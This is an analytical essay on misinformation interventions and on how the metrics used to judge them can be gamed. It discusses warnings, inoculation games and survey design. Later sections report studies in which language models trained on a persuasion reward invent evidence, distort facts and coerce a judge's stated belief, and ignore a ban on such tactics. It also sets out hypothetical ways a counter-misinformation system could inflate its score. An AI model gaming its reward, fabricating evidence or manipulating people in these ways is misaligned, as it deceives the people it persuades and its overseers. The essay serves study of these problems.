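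They also calculated discernment, the ability to tell true from false, by subtraction. Only the two fact-checks improved it, and only in the United States. In Poland, the news story without context made it worse. For the rest, the data were too uncertain to show whether discernment had improved or worsened. The redesigned versions generally did no better than the standard ones, but the differences were subtle, and more than a third of participants failed a question that checked whether they had noticed what they were shown.

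An intervention that improves discernment in an experiment can still increase the number of mistakes people make outside it. The American fact-check that stressed the source lowered belief in false statements 3.3 times as much as belief in true ones, which appears beneficial in an experiment with similar numbers of each. But if a point on the scale matters equally for both kinds of statement, and the doubt spreads to all the news people read, the fact-check does more good than harm only when false claims make up more than about 23% of that news. For the news story without context, the threshold is about 47%.

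The second of these assumptions is doubtful. Participants rated political statements a few minutes after reading about misinformation, and there is no evidence that they later distrusted information on other subjects, such as football results. All the American effects had disappeared when Hoes and colleagues surveyed the participants again a week later. General trust in journalists, scientists and other institutions hardly changed in any of the three countries.

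Van der Meer, Hameleers and Ohme (2023), in *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?*, measured only how credible people found true news. In January 2022 they had 1,305 Americans read an article and then rate the credibility of four accurate headlines from 0 to 100. Some read a false article, which either denied that humans cause climate change or described a corrupt elite controlling the media. Others read one of these false articles followed by a fact-check, a warning that misinformation is everywhere, or a notice explaining that misinformation is a small part of the news. A control group read about the restoration of a painting.

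The warning lowered the credibility of the accurate headlines, and so did the false article on its own. When a fact-check followed the false article, people rated the headlines about as credible as the control group did. People who read the notice about rarity found the headlines more credible than those who read the warning, but no more credible than the control group did. Van der Meer and colleagues suggest that a fact-check makes the threat seem less prominent, which might explain why credibility did not fall.

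Their experiment included no false headlines, so it can't show whether participants became worse at telling true from false or just more cautious. It does show that just telling people about the problem of misinformation can make them doubt accurate news. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham describe an earlier experiment by Clayton and others (2020), in which a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in both true and false headlines.

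Warnings don't affect everyone in the same way. In *Striking the balance between fake and real*, researchers varied how specific a warning was and whether it also mentioned how common honest information is. They found no overall effect on how well people told true from false. Under some conditions, the warnings lowered belief in misinformation and in accurate information, and people's existing trust in the media played a key role. A system that reported only an average could therefore miss harm to particular groups.

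### The dispute over inoculation games

Another approach, which psychologists call inoculation, gives people a weakened dose of manipulation so that they will recognise it later. In the online game *Bad News*, the player becomes a producer of fake news who gains followers by impersonating people, stirring up emotions and spreading conspiracy theories. It takes about 15 minutes, and people have played it more than a million times. The World Health Organization and the British Cabinet Office support *Go Viral!*, a five-minute game about COVID-19.

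Early trials found that players rated fake news as less reliable after the game than before it. But Modirrousta-Galian and Higham mention one team that left ratings of true news out of its main analysis and another that collected such ratings but didn't report them. Both teams had in effect judged the game only by how players rated fake news.

The reanalysis covered data from five published papers. It measured people's ability to tell true items from fake ones as the chance that a person would rate a random true item above a random fake one. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect judgment. The measure doesn't assume that responses to true and fake items follow matching bell curves. A separate index of response bias runs from −1 for someone who accepts everything to 1 for someone who rejects everything.

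In one trial, 96 people played *Bad News*. Their score for telling true items from fake ones moved from 0.73 to 0.75, a change that could easily be due to chance, while their bias toward calling items false rose from 0.07 to 0.24. A control group's bias barely changed. In another trial, 58 players had an ability score of 0.88 both before and after the game, but their bias rose from −0.16 to 0.14. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham conclude that when the true and fake items were comparable, the games made people more inclined to call any item false without making them better at telling the two apart.

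The largest dataset fits this conclusion less well. Among 13,564 people who played *Bad News*, the ability to tell true items from fake ones rose from 0.88 to 0.91, and response bias rose from −0.09 to 0.04. The reanalysis treats the change in ability as almost negligible and the change in bias as more substantial. But these players accepted nearly as many true items as before and fewer fake ones, which is what the game's designers wanted.

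In the last row of the table of mistakes, acceptance of true claims stays at 60%, but response bias (c) rises from 0.14 to 0.51 because people reject more false claims, and so more claims overall. A rise in c is therefore a sign of blanket distrust only if belief in true claims has also fallen.

The main reply, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), came two years later and reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that games and videos both made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news, with no increase in response bias. Sander van der Linden co-wrote both this paper and the 2019 *Bad News* trial that supplied its largest dataset. That doesn't make the result wrong, and 33 experiments are much better evidence than a handful.

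*Re-Examining the Bad News Game* tested the game with Indian headlines. In the part of the experiment that most closely matched an earlier trial, players became more inclined to reject headlines but no better at judging them. The details of the training may also matter. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues found, in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, that adding exercises with feedback improved players' judgment. On current evidence, inoculation can probably improve judgment, but some versions probably produce mainly caution. An agency that measured only belief in fake news could not tell whether the version it bought had improved people's judgment or mainly made them more cautious.

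### Teaching tactics without teaching distrust

A recent experiment shows that a single added instruction can make a large difference. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) started with 214,646 claims that fact-checkers in 51 languages had reviewed. They used a language model to help sort the persuasion tactics in these claims into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims. Conspiracy theories tended to appear with fear and fabricated information.

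They turned the results into a briefing on which tactics appear in misinformation, how often, and in what combinations. The danger is that honest people use many of the same tactics. A health ministry appeals to authority when it cites its chief doctor, and to fear when it describes a dangerous disease. The full briefing therefore included a reminder that using a persuasion tactic does not by itself make a claim false.

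Guo and colleagues first gave the briefing to GPT-4o-mini, a language model that answered as 50 simulated Americans. It rated 240 false claims and 40 true ones on a scale from 1 to 7. All the claims concerned events after the model's training data ended, so that data contained little about them. Without a briefing, the model rated true claims 0.77 points higher than false ones on average. A simple prompt to think about accuracy made no difference. The reminder alone widened the gap to 1.00, the tactics alone widened it to 1.61, and the two together widened it to 2.06. With the full briefing, the average rating of true claims rose from 4.03 to 4.69 and that of false ones fell from 3.25 to 2.63.

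A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reacted differently. Among claims for which it reported no factual basis, the tactics alone lowered its average rating of true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 but did not lower its average rating of false ones. The gap between the two averages halved from 0.88 to 0.44, so the lesson about misinformation made the model worse at telling true claims from false ones. Adding the reminder widened the gap to 1.96.

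This matters for automated systems because platforms already use language models to screen content. An operator who tested the tactics briefing on GPT-4o-mini, found that it worked and then moved it to Gemini could end up with a filter that treated accurate posts as doubtful. A test that contained only false claims would not reveal the problem. Guo and colleagues ran such a test with 2,000 false claims to see whether the playbook could help an attacker. They note that it measures how far belief falls but not discernment.

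They then ran a trial with 749 American adults. Some groups read about the tactics and practised on three claims with feedback. Everyone rated 7 true and 13 false claims. Unlike Gemini, people who learned the tactics without the reminder believed the true claims about as much as everyone else did, with all five groups at 5.08 to 5.09 on the seven-point scale.

The average benefit was uncertain too. The full briefing widened the gap between true and false claims by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, which was not statistically significant. An exploratory analysis found that belief in false claims fell by 0.23 points. The benefit was clearer for claims on topics that people called unfamiliar, where the gap widened by 0.42 points, compared with 0.04 for familiar ones. But people reported their familiarity after the briefing, so the briefing may have influenced their answers.

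The result for true claims is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a small amount of distrust. Guo and colleagues decided in advance to treat any difference below 0.3 standard deviations as equivalent to no change. Hoes and colleagues found American losses of only 0.15 to 0.19, so a loss of that size could have passed the test. However, the ratings themselves show no sign of such a loss, and they are better evidence than the formal test.

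The briefing also took more effort than a slogan. In the groups that studied tactics, 85% of people completed the experiment, compared with 92% in the others. A system rewarded for reducing belief quickly and with little effort would tend to drop the practice exercises. It might also drop the reminder that persuasive claims can be true, since that has no obvious benefit for a score based on false claims.

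### How much distrust is too much

Some distrust is useful. In *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, Gawronski, Nahon and Ng argue that people fall for misinformation for different reasons and that interventions should be tailored to those reasons. On that view, a general warning might help a person who believes almost anything, but it would harm someone who already rejects a lot of accurate news.

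In *Misinformation and higher-order evidence*, Ball, Koliousis and colleagues (2024) simulated what happens when a whole community becomes distrustful. In one version, 64 doctors choose between an old drug that works half the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time. The doctors don't know whether the new drug is slightly better or slightly worse. Those who think it is better keep trying it and reporting their results, and everyone updates their beliefs until they agree or the simulation reaches 20,000 rounds.

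Some of the doctors are unreliable and either report random results or lie about what happened. The others know how many of their colleagues are unreliable, but not which ones. They can take every report at face value or give each one less weight based on the share of doctors who are unreliable. Ball and colleagues ran 500 simulations for each combination.

When every doctor was reliable, 97.8% of the communities that reached agreement got the right answer. When about half of the doctors were liars, only 39.8% of the trusting communities that agreed were right, compared with 98.4% of the distrustful ones. Distrust also helped when about three quarters of the doctors reported random results: 96.9% of the distrustful communities that agreed were right, compared with 70% of the trusting ones.

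Distrustful communities were usually slower to reach the truth. In this last case, those that found it typically needed 1,315 rounds, while trusting ones needed 847. In 43 of the 500 distrustful runs, the doctors had not agreed when the simulation ended, compared with 2 of the trusting runs.

Unlike the public, these doctors know exactly how much distrust their community deserves. If a system convinces people that half of all news is false when the real figure is 5%, they will give too little weight to a lot of good evidence. Ball and colleagues didn't simulate this mistake, but in their model it would presumably slow learning without making the answer much more accurate, because there would be few bad reports to guard against.

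Their other simulation used a network based on the emails of 1,005 people at a European research institution. When they turned only the ten best-connected members into liars, the community typically took 60% longer to reach an average confidence of 70% in the truth. They ran just ten simulations of each kind, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that dealing with a few influential sources could achieve a lot without asking everyone to distrust everyone else.

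Some evidence suggests that people already doubt true news too much. According to Guo and colleagues, a 2025 meta-analysis by Pfänder and Altay found that people doubt true news more than they believe false news. The acceptance rates that Acerbi and colleagues used also imply that people reject 40% of true items and accept 30% of false ones. In the experiment by van der Meer and colleagues, participants rated the credibility of accurate headlines at only about 56 out of 100 on average.

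Experiments may exaggerate this doubt. Van der Meer and colleagues removed the names of the news outlets, which readers normally rely on, and they acknowledge that just asking people to rate credibility might make them suspicious. Readers can also reasonably withhold belief from an unfamiliar headline until they have read the article. But if most of the news people see is accurate, the average reader would probably gain more from believing a little more of it than from becoming more suspicious.

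Distrust is most likely when a message describes misinformation as a general threat, and less likely when it addresses one claim. Even so, the fact-checks in Hoes's experiments sometimes lowered belief in true statements. The measured drops in belief are far smaller than the fall from 60% to 31% in the worked illustration, and they may last only a few days.

That is reassuring about a single message, but the agency's system would send messages all year. The effects that Hoes's experiment found in the United States were gone after a week, so the system would score best by repeating its general warnings before each weekly survey. None of these experiments tested how a year of such warnings would affect belief in accurate news.

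## Improving the score through the list of claims or the answers people give

A year of general warnings would change what people believe, even if for the worse, but the flagged-claim belief rate can also fall with little change in belief. The rate depends on which claims are on the list and what people are willing to say in a survey, and a system that searches hard enough for a lower rate may exploit both.

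### Easy claims and fading claims

Suppose half of the agency's 100 claims are rumours about the week's news and half are long-standing claims about vaccines or elections. Belief in each starts at 30%. Over a year, people forget the rumours and belief in them drops to 10%, while belief in the long-standing claims stays at 30%. The average falls from 30% to 20% even if the system does nothing.

If the system does act, it gains most by targeting beliefs that are easy to change. A message about an old photograph might change 20 minds in 100, while a message about vaccines that takes the same effort might change two. Because the rate counts both claims equally, the system would focus on the photograph even if the vaccine claim did far more harm.

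NewsGuard's index gives a sense of how far the choice of claims can move a belief rate. The rate was 49% in June 2025 and peaked at 64% in July and August. NewsGuard's averages, as quoted by beSpacific, were 50% for June to November and 46% for June to December. These imply a December rate of about 22%, or between 15% and 29% allowing for rounding. Americans are very unlikely to have become that much better at judging news since August. NewsGuard suggests that the monthly changes may have less to do with gullibility than with how fast, how far and how appealingly a particular claim spread.

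NewsGuard picks new claims every month. If an agency instead keeps a fixed list, it probably added many of the claims when they were most popular, and belief in those was likely to fall anyway. To find out how much its system had contributed, the agency would have to choose some claims at random, keep the system from addressing them, and compare the change in belief with that for the other claims.

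The system may also help to decide what goes on the list. Suppose its classifier finds another 100 false claims, all of them absurd, that only 5% of people believe. Adding them cuts the average belief rate from 30% to 17.5% without changing anyone's mind. An auditor checking the list for errors would find none, because every new entry is false. The contractor who lobbied to add dying rumours was dishonest, but this can happen without a dishonest person, as long as the system has some influence over the list and is rewarded for a lower rate. This worry is based on the incentives, not on a documented case.

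There is better evidence that the people who flag claims affect which ones make the list. *Essays on Understanding and Combating Misinformation at Scale* (Allen, 2024) reports work on Birdwatch, Twitter's pilot scheme for fact-checking by users. Its volunteers were more likely to challenge posts by people they disagreed with politically. If one side supplied most of the volunteers, falsehoods popular with that side would tend to stay off the list.

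Many false claims never receive a flag from the crowd. According to EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026), NewsGuard found no Community Note (Community Notes was formerly Birdwatch) on 93.1% of false claims about the American midterm elections. The news agency AFP reported that figure without explaining the calculation, so it may not be precise. But a belief rate based only on claims with a note would have missed most of the false claims NewsGuard tracked.

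### True stories that mislead

A complete list of false claims would still leave out accurate material that misleads people. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, estimated how much such material mattered for COVID-19 vaccines. They studied how 13,206 links about the vaccines from the first three months of 2021 affected the vaccination intentions of about 233 million American Facebook users. They reasoned that a story can change behaviour on a large scale only if many people see it and find it persuasive, so they combined experimental measurements of persuasion with Facebook's data on exposure.

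The two experiments had 18,725 participants. VaccineNation, a vaccine news site, describes both. In one, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 items that fact-checkers had debunked, and were asked before and after how willing they were to get the vaccine. Seeing a single debunked item lowered people's intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points on average. The other experiment used the same procedure with 10,122 people and 90 widely shared articles.

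A separate group rated the headlines for qualities such as plausibility, familiarity and political slant. The only quality that consistently predicted how much a headline lowered intentions was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for a person's health. False headlines tended to have a larger effect, but the difference was no longer significant once the team accounted for suggested harm.

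The researchers could not test all 13,206 links this way. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) explains that they used crowd ratings and language-processing software to predict how persuasive each remaining link would be, then weighted each prediction by the link's number of views. Links that fact-checkers had flagged received 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion total views, or 0.3%.

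Flagged links received 8.7 million views among 233 million users, or about 0.037 views per user. If each view lowers intentions by 1.5 points, the average loss is roughly 0.06 points per user. The team's more careful figure was 0.05 points, according to CIDRAP's *Study*, a summary from an infectious-disease research centre. For vaccine-sceptical links that nobody had flagged, it was 2.28 points, or 46 times as much.

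One of these unflagged links was a *Chicago Tribune* story about a "healthy" doctor who died two weeks after vaccination. It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. The article said the cause of death was not yet known, but many Facebook users would have seen only the headline.

A counter-influence system that removed every flagged link would have recovered about 2% of the estimated loss in vaccination intentions, but its operators could truthfully have reported that nobody was seeing flagged claims any more.

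The factor of 46 is less certain than it looks. Facebook was already showing flagged links to fewer people, so part of the difference may reflect the success of its moderation. The data also left out videos, photographs and text that users posted directly. VaccineNation describes the total effect as a lower bound for this reason, but including those posts could raise or lower the ratio, since false claims may be more common in them. Weighting by views also seems to assume that a tenth alarming headline has as much effect as the first. If repeated headlines have less effect, the method exaggerates the influence of unflagged stories most, because people saw far more of them. Still, these problems would have to be very large to reverse the result.

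The team also estimated that about 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if they had not seen the sceptical stories. In Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), Allen calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure. A 2.3-point drop in intentions among 233 million people is about 5.4 million people, so the estimate implies that just over half of them would have gone on to get the vaccine.

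A more basic objection is that accurate content isn't misinformation just because it makes people less willing to have a vaccine. In Pulitzer Center's *A Field's Dilemmas* (2024), a feature on misinformation research, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says it isn't useful to call the *Tribune* story misinformation, and complains that colleagues "sweep up everything into this term". Van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association. They call the same headline a good example of misinformation because it implied, without evidence, that the vaccine had caused the death.

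The consensus statement has a good case on this one headline, but Nyhan's objection is serious for the wider estimate. Allen and colleagues measured vaccination intentions, which can fall because someone has been misled or because they have learned something true. An accurate report of a rare side effect would make the vaccine seem more harmful and might well lower intentions, while leaving readers better informed. Researchers could separate these two causes by asking people, before and after reading, how many deaths they think the vaccine causes per million doses, and checking whether their answers become more or less accurate.

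Allen and colleagues mostly respect the distinction and call the unflagged stories "vaccine-skeptical", but *Studied on social media*, a press release from the journal's publisher, AAAS, calls them "unflagged misinformation". An agency that made the same mistake could respond to the 46-fold estimate by adding sceptical stories to its list. It would then be measuring how willing people are to follow health advice, and its system could improve its score by suppressing accurate reports.

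The problem also arises with election news. Allen told Penn Engineering that the most popular Facebook story before the 2020 election was about military ballots in the trash, most of them for Donald Trump. The story was true, but the headline didn't mention that there were only nine ballots, seven of them for Trump. Kate Starbird, who studies election misinformation, told the Pulitzer Center's reporter that organised campaigns often work by amplifying selected news, most or all of which can be true. A campaign that used only true stories wouldn't show up on a list of false claims.

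### When another belief takes its place

A person can also give up the claim on the list but keep the idea behind it. Suppose the flagged claim is that a vaccine has killed 10,000 people. A believer reads the correction, accepts that the number is invented, and concludes that officials must be hiding the real one. If belief in the flagged claim falls from 30% to 15%, but two thirds of those who dropped it now believe in a cover-up, only 5 points of the 15-point improvement come from people who gave up the idea as well. The new belief is also harder to correct, because it contains no number to check.

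*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reviews psychological research which found that false claims often go on influencing people's reasoning after a retraction, and that corrections work better if they supply another explanation of the same events. People who are told only that a claim is false are left without an explanation, and may accept one from the next rumour.

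There is little direct evidence of replacement, since a survey limited to the corrected claim can't detect it. The closest result comes from an experiment by Nyhan and others, which *A self-affirmation exercise does not improve intentions to vaccinate among parents* describes and tries to extend. Parents who received scientific information about the safety of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine became less likely to believe that it causes autism, but those who started with negative attitudes to vaccines also became less willing to vaccinate future children. The agency would have counted this as a success. These parents may have replaced the autism claim with other reasons for refusing, but a reminder of the controversy, or irritation at the message, could have had the same effect.

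Something similar may happen to the content that people post. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* traces groups of vaccine-sceptical accounts before and after the company began to remove posts and penalise repeat offenders. These groups produced about 25% of the sampled tweets before the policies and about 60% by the end of 2022. Their posts also spread further, from roughly one retweet per 500 followers to one per 200. While Twitter applied a "five strikes" rule, most of the sceptical groups were more active than earlier trends predicted, and their activity also rose relative to pro-vaccine accounts, so the changes weren't only due to other people losing interest in the subject. These data describe groups and posts, so they can't show whether any individual swapped one belief for another.

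### What people say and what they believe

Even with a perfect list of claims, the agency would know only what people say they believe. A respondent may guess which answer the researchers want and give it, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who believes a flagged claim may not admit it because they are embarrassed, or because they suspect that the agency asking also penalises people who post the claim. Others may give an answer they don't believe, to support their political side or to annoy the interviewer.

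An AI system that talks to people and then asks what they think is especially prone to demand effects. In the experiment by Rani and colleagues, participants judged whether news items were real or fake and then discussed them with a chatbot, which tried to talk them out of any wrong answers. Those who had started with a wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations. Many probably found the chatbot's evidence convincing. But someone who was tired of arguing could give the same corrected rating as someone whose mind had changed, and a system rewarded for corrected ratings would receive the same reward in both cases.

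The easiest way for a system to lower measured belief may be to get people to answer "Not Sure". In August 2025, according to beSpacific, 35% of Americans believed that AI-generated pictures and videos of Donald Trump with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein were authentic, and another 38% were unsure. That leaves 27% who recognised them as fakes. If a system persuaded half of the believers to say that they were unsure, belief would fall to 17.5%, but the share who recognised the fakes would still be 27%. The change would be real progress for some of those believers, but others might have learned only that "Not Sure" is the safer answer.

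The agency can estimate how many people hide their belief in a flagged claim by asking for a total that conceals each person's answer. It gives half of its respondents four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus the flagged claim, then asks everyone only how many of the statements they believe. If the averages are 1.90 and 2.15, about 25% of the second group believe the claim. If only 15% admit this when asked directly, another 10% presumably believe it but don't say so.

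This method is much less precise than the direct question. With 1,000 respondents, and totals that typically differ from the average by about one statement, the estimate could easily be wrong by 12 points in either direction, compared with about 2 points for the direct question. An agency under pressure to show monthly progress would probably choose the direct question. It could instead pay people for correct answers, which gives them a reason to answer seriously but also a reason to guess what the agency considers correct.

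Researchers could also check whether people's behaviour changes, but they rarely do. The Pulitzer Center's feature cites a review of 759 misinformation studies, less than 1% of which looked at what participants later did. Thomas Wood, a political scientist who has tested whether corrections change behaviour, says in the same feature that they reduce false beliefs quite effectively but don't change how people vote or whether they get vaccinated. Some participants may have only claimed to change their minds, but it is at least as likely that the false belief was never their main reason for acting. Similarly, van der Linden and colleagues report that misinformation itself has large effects on beliefs but much smaller ones on attitudes and intentions.

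Language models can also act against their stated judgments. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested five models as assistants with simulated tools for tasks such as making payments and sending messages. The test used 196 false notices that other language models had written. Some were requests for money or passwords, and others were announcements of changes to schedules, locations or procedures. Each model first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7, and then a user asked it to follow the notice. Even when the models had rated a notice 3 or lower, they carried out the harmful action in 27% to 99% of cases, depending on the model.

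One model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, refused every false request for money or passwords. But it acted on 48% of the other notices, even though it rated their credibility at only 1.7 on average. When the team made notices look more like scams, credibility ratings across the models fell by almost a full point, but the rate of harmful actions fell by only about 5 percentage points.

These results are only suggestive about people. Kanaan and colleagues didn't test human beliefs, and they treat a rating as something a model expresses, without assuming the model believes it. Developers train assistants to do what users ask, and the request explains much of the gap. When the user just forwarded the notice and asked the assistant to handle it appropriately, harmful actions on distrusted notices fell from 67% to 27%. A person who doubts a demand for payment has their own money at stake, and usually nobody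 is telling them to pay. The models also couldn't check many of the schedule changes, and their actions had no real consequences.

In the experiment, harmful actions were 15 percentage points more common on average without the rating question, so just asking about credibility had made the models more careful. If people react the same way, an agency that surveys the same panel every week will gradually make its members more careful than the public they are supposed to represent. It could avoid this by surveying new people each time.

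### Measuring belief more faithfully

Before naming any claim in a survey, the agency could ask an open question, such as what people have heard about the vaccine's safety and what they think of it. Coders who did not know which claims the system had targeted would then sort the answers. People who now believed in a cover-up would have a chance to say so. Open answers are slower to analyse and often ambiguous, so they would work better as a check on the belief rate than as a replacement for it.

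The survey could also record what people do, but behaviour is hard to interpret. In the spring of 2020, about 800 people in Iran died of methanol poisoning, and news reports attributed the deaths to a rumour that drinking alcohol protected against COVID-19. According to the Pulitzer Center, later research suggested that most of the victims had been drinking bootleg alcohol for pleasure or escape. An agency that had ended belief in the rumour might have seen little change in deaths and wrongly concluded that people were lying in its surveys. Averages can also hide harm. Millions of people came across the false story that a Washington pizza restaurant was holding children captive, and one of them went there and fired a gun. Nyhan suspects that most of the harm comes from a small group who consume a great deal of misinformation, and a survey of 1,000 people would include very few of them.

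The score also depends on when the agency surveys people. Scimex's *Fact-checking can immediately change false beliefs about COVID-19, but only briefly* describes American research in which fact-checks reduced false beliefs, often most among the most misinformed people, but with little evidence of a lasting effect. The researchers suggest that the volume of other COVID-19 news may have overwhelmed the corrections. A survey on the day of a campaign would give a much better result than one a month later.

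The chatbot experiment by Rani and colleagues included both delayed tests and items the chatbot had never discussed. In weeks 0, 2 and 4, 67 people judged four news items, talked about them with the chatbot, judged them again, and then judged new items alone. Accuracy on the discussed items rose by an average of 21 percentage points. An agency that looked only at those items would have seen a large gain in every session. But accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, almost entirely because people missed more of the fakes.

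The experiment had no control group without the chatbot, and 38 of the original 105 participants dropped out or failed attention checks. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that tiredness may also explain part of the decline. Performance at the start of each session, before anyone had talked to the chatbot, fell only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could have been chance. The participants may not have lost any lasting skill, but they showed no sign of gaining any after a month of conversations that corrected most of their mistakes.

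## Changing minds with false or coercive arguments

The belief rate can also fall because people really have changed their minds, but for bad reasons. Suppose the agency rewards its chatbot for each percentage point that a person's belief in a flagged claim drops during a conversation. Someone is 80% sure that a vaccine has killed 10,000 people. If the chatbot explains how doctors report deaths after vaccination, and why most of those deaths had other causes, the person's belief drops to 40%. If it instead invents a confession by the man who started the rumour, belief drops to 10%. The chatbot therefore earns 40 points for the honest explanation and 70 for the invented confession.

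This reward is the difference between a person's answers before and after the conversation, so the chatbot's behavior affects it only by changing the second answer. Real evidence can also run out or fail to address the point that bothers a particular person, while a chatbot can always invent evidence that addresses it.

### Training a model to persuade

Researchers have begun to train language models on rewards of this kind. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained a small model to move another model towards endorsing a claim. They rewarded it only for how much its messages improved on the result expected without a message. After training, it persuaded about as well as much larger models.

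Their setup comes from Bayesian persuasion, a theory that the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. It describes how someone with information can steer a perfectly rational listener only by choosing what to reveal. Suppose a reader knows that three of ten rumours are false, but not which three, and stops believing any rumour that is at least as likely to be false as true. If a system names the three false rumours, the reader stops believing those three. If it labels them "doubtful" along with three of the seven true ones, the reader stops believing all six, because half of the labelled rumours are false. The reader has reasoned correctly and the system has not lied, but a system rewarded for disbelief gets twice the reward by withholding some of its information.

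Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, tested whether such a reward also leads the persuader to invent facts. They used records of 1,221 criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each trial has a fixed list of evidence, so researchers can check whether the persuader has made something up.

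One language model played the prosecutor and could see the evidence. Another played a judge who could not. The prosecutor argued for conviction over three rounds, and after each round the judge gave a probability that the defendant was guilty. A neutral judge started at 50%. A stubborn judge started at 10%, with instructions to change its view only for overwhelming proof. The prosecutor's reward was:

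final belief in guilt − initial belief in guilt

It also received a small bonus for formatting its answers correctly. Wei and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, for 100 steps on 1,121 of the trials and tested them on the other 100. The prosecutor's instructions included the sentence "Be honest about what you present", but honesty had no effect on the reward.

Training raised the average shift in the stubborn judge's belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. Both trained prosecutors therefore moved the judge's belief from 10% to about 96% on average. Some of the 100 test cases must have been much weaker than others, so a judge who ended up almost certain in nearly all of them can't have been responding much to the real evidence.

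The models invented about one fact per trial against this judge before training and more than six afterwards. The smaller model made something up in 73% of trials against the neutral judge and in nearly all trials against the stubborn one. The fabrication also carried over to two tasks outside the training, in which the models played a house seller and a nutritionist.

One transcript shows how a judge, by explaining its doubts, can show a prosecutor what evidence to invent. Two men were on trial for stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. In the first round, the prosecutor relied mostly on real evidence, and the judge's belief in guilt rose from 10% to 45%. The judge objected that there was no eyewitness to the theft and no confession. In the second round, the prosecutor produced a confession, supposedly a note in one defendant's handwriting, and described surveillance video from a pub, although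 the trial took place no later than 1913.

The trained prosecutors also pressured the judge. In the same trial, the prosecutor declared that the evidence raised the probability of guilt to over 90%, dictating the number on which its reward depended. Wei and colleagues call this tactic belief coercion. A chatbot that told people what to answer in the agency's survey would be doing much the same thing.

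The team analysed 8,800 conversations to see which tactics were associated with success, allowing for differences between cases, models and instructions. Misrepresenting real evidence, belief coercion and invention had some of the strongest associations with a higher final belief in guilt. Several legitimate tactics, including logical argument, were also associated with success. The training gave the models no reason to prefer honest persuasion, but these correlations suggest, without proving, that it would also have earned a good reward.

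Some of the inventions were probably mistakes, since the models didn't always recognise them as false. The team gave the models invented claims from different stages of training and asked whether each was true of the case. Claims invented later in training were more blatant and so easier to spot, but models with more training were worse at recognising any given set of claims as false. The models also made more errors when asked in the middle of the trial than outside it. If an agency checked its chatbot by asking it whether its claims were true, the check would become less reliable as training went on.

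### Attempts to keep the persuader honest

Wei and colleagues first gave the models instructions that defined 31 permitted tactics and 11 forbidden ones. Before any training on the persuasion reward, these instructions reduced the number of forbidden tactics per trial by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one. Adding 614 clean examples from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, brought the reductions to 45% and 16%, respectively.

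Most of this improvement wore off once the models began training on the reward for belief change, although those that had seen GPT-5.4-mini's examples still used somewhat fewer prohibited tactics. In some transcripts, the model's written reasoning referred to the ban on these tactics, but the model used them anyway.

Penalties had a more lasting effect. The team subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of forbidden tactic that an AI auditor found in a trial. After 200 steps, forbidden tactics had fallen by 57% in the smaller model and 55% in the larger one. But the shift in the judge's belief grew by only 27% and 26%, compared with about 76% and 132% when the models trained on belief change alone. Combining the penalty with GPT-5.4-mini's examples gave the best results. Forbidden tactics fell by 72% and about 60%, while the shift in belief grew by 31% and 49%.

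The penalty reduced coercion more than it reduced invention and distortion. It applied once for each kind of tactic, however often the model used it, so a second invented witness added nothing to the penalty. And if an invented confession moved the judge from 45% to 90%, the gain in reward still exceeded the 0.3 penalty.

The AI auditor that imposed the penalties also measured the improvement, so the models could in principle have learned to avoid being caught by it. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts in a sample of 30 conversations, some from models halfway through the penalty training. That is reassuring, but the sample was small. The reviewers were also checking the auditor's answers, which is easier to do carelessly than judging from scratch. The permitted tactics include time pressure and appeals to guilt and fear, so a model could obey every rule and still treat people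 in ways many would object to.

The team gave the models extra training in recognising made-up evidence. The models became almost perfect at it but went on using forbidden tactics about as often as before, presumably because these tactics still earned a reward.

These results come from small models, the largest of which had about 14 billion parameters. The judge was also unusually easy to deceive, because it was a language model instructed that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. A person would be less likely to believe in surveillance video from before the First World War. The task also differs from debunking, because the prosecutor had to argue for guilt however weak the case was, whereas a system that answers false claims usually has the better evidence.

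### Persuasion and accuracy with human listeners

Much larger experiments on people have found a milder version of the same problem. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with British adults about 707 political issues. The full text reports 76,977 participants, while a summary with a nearly identical title, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, gives 42,357. The team also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

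The models were most persuasive when their instructions stressed facts and evidence. These conversations shifted opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when the models were simply told to be as persuasive as possible. But these conversations also contained more errors. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

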